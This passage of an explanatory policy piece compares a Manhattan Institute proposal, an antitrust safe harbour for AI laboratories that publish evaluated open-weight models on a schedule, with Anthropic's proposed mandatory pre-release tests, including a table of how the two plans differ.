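Longpre's safe harbour would protect outside researchers from AI companies. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour from competition law for the large laboratories, which want to cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

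The institute, a free-market think tank, argues that developers choose Qwen or DeepSeek partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. It says a release schedule would fix this without a ban on Chinese models or a large public subsidy. Competition between the companies hosting the American weights would then lower prices, as it has for Chinese weights.

The effect of the safe harbour depends on how soon a laboratory must publish a model's weights. If the deadline were six months after the model went on sale, the release would often add little to what attackers could already download, because open models were only four to seven months behind in cyber ability in July. The laboratory would also have had half a year of exclusive sales. If the deadline were two months, the release would probably be the strongest open model in the world, and the laboratory might prefer to do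 without the safe harbour.

Anthropic's proposal for mandatory tests has one important thing in common with this plan, because both would have independent experts examine a powerful model before anyone could download it. Otherwise they work quite differently:

| | Manhattan Institute's safe harbour | Anthropic's mandatory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | Laboratories that want the antitrust protection | Every developer of a sufficiently capable model |
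| If the model passes | The laboratory must publish an open-weight version | The developer may release it, open or closed |
| If the model fails | The laboratory keeps the weights private and can go on selling access | The government could block the release |

Under the safe harbour, a laboratory that earns most of its money from a closed model might be happy to see the open version fail, so evaluators would have to watch for laboratories that exaggerate danger as well as those that hide it. Under Anthropic's plan, by contrast, the developer nearly always wants to pass.

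The safe harbour also doesn't constrain developers that don't need antitrust protection. Meta or a start-up could publish a dangerous model without it. Mandatory tests would cover both, but they wouldn't give businesses a good American model to download. Congress could require tests for every developer and offer antitrust protection to laboratories that then publish their models. Moonshot and Z.ai would still be outside American law, although, as MacCarthy suggests, a government could require models to pass the tests before they are sold or hosted in the United States. He hopes this would also give China a reason to cooperate.
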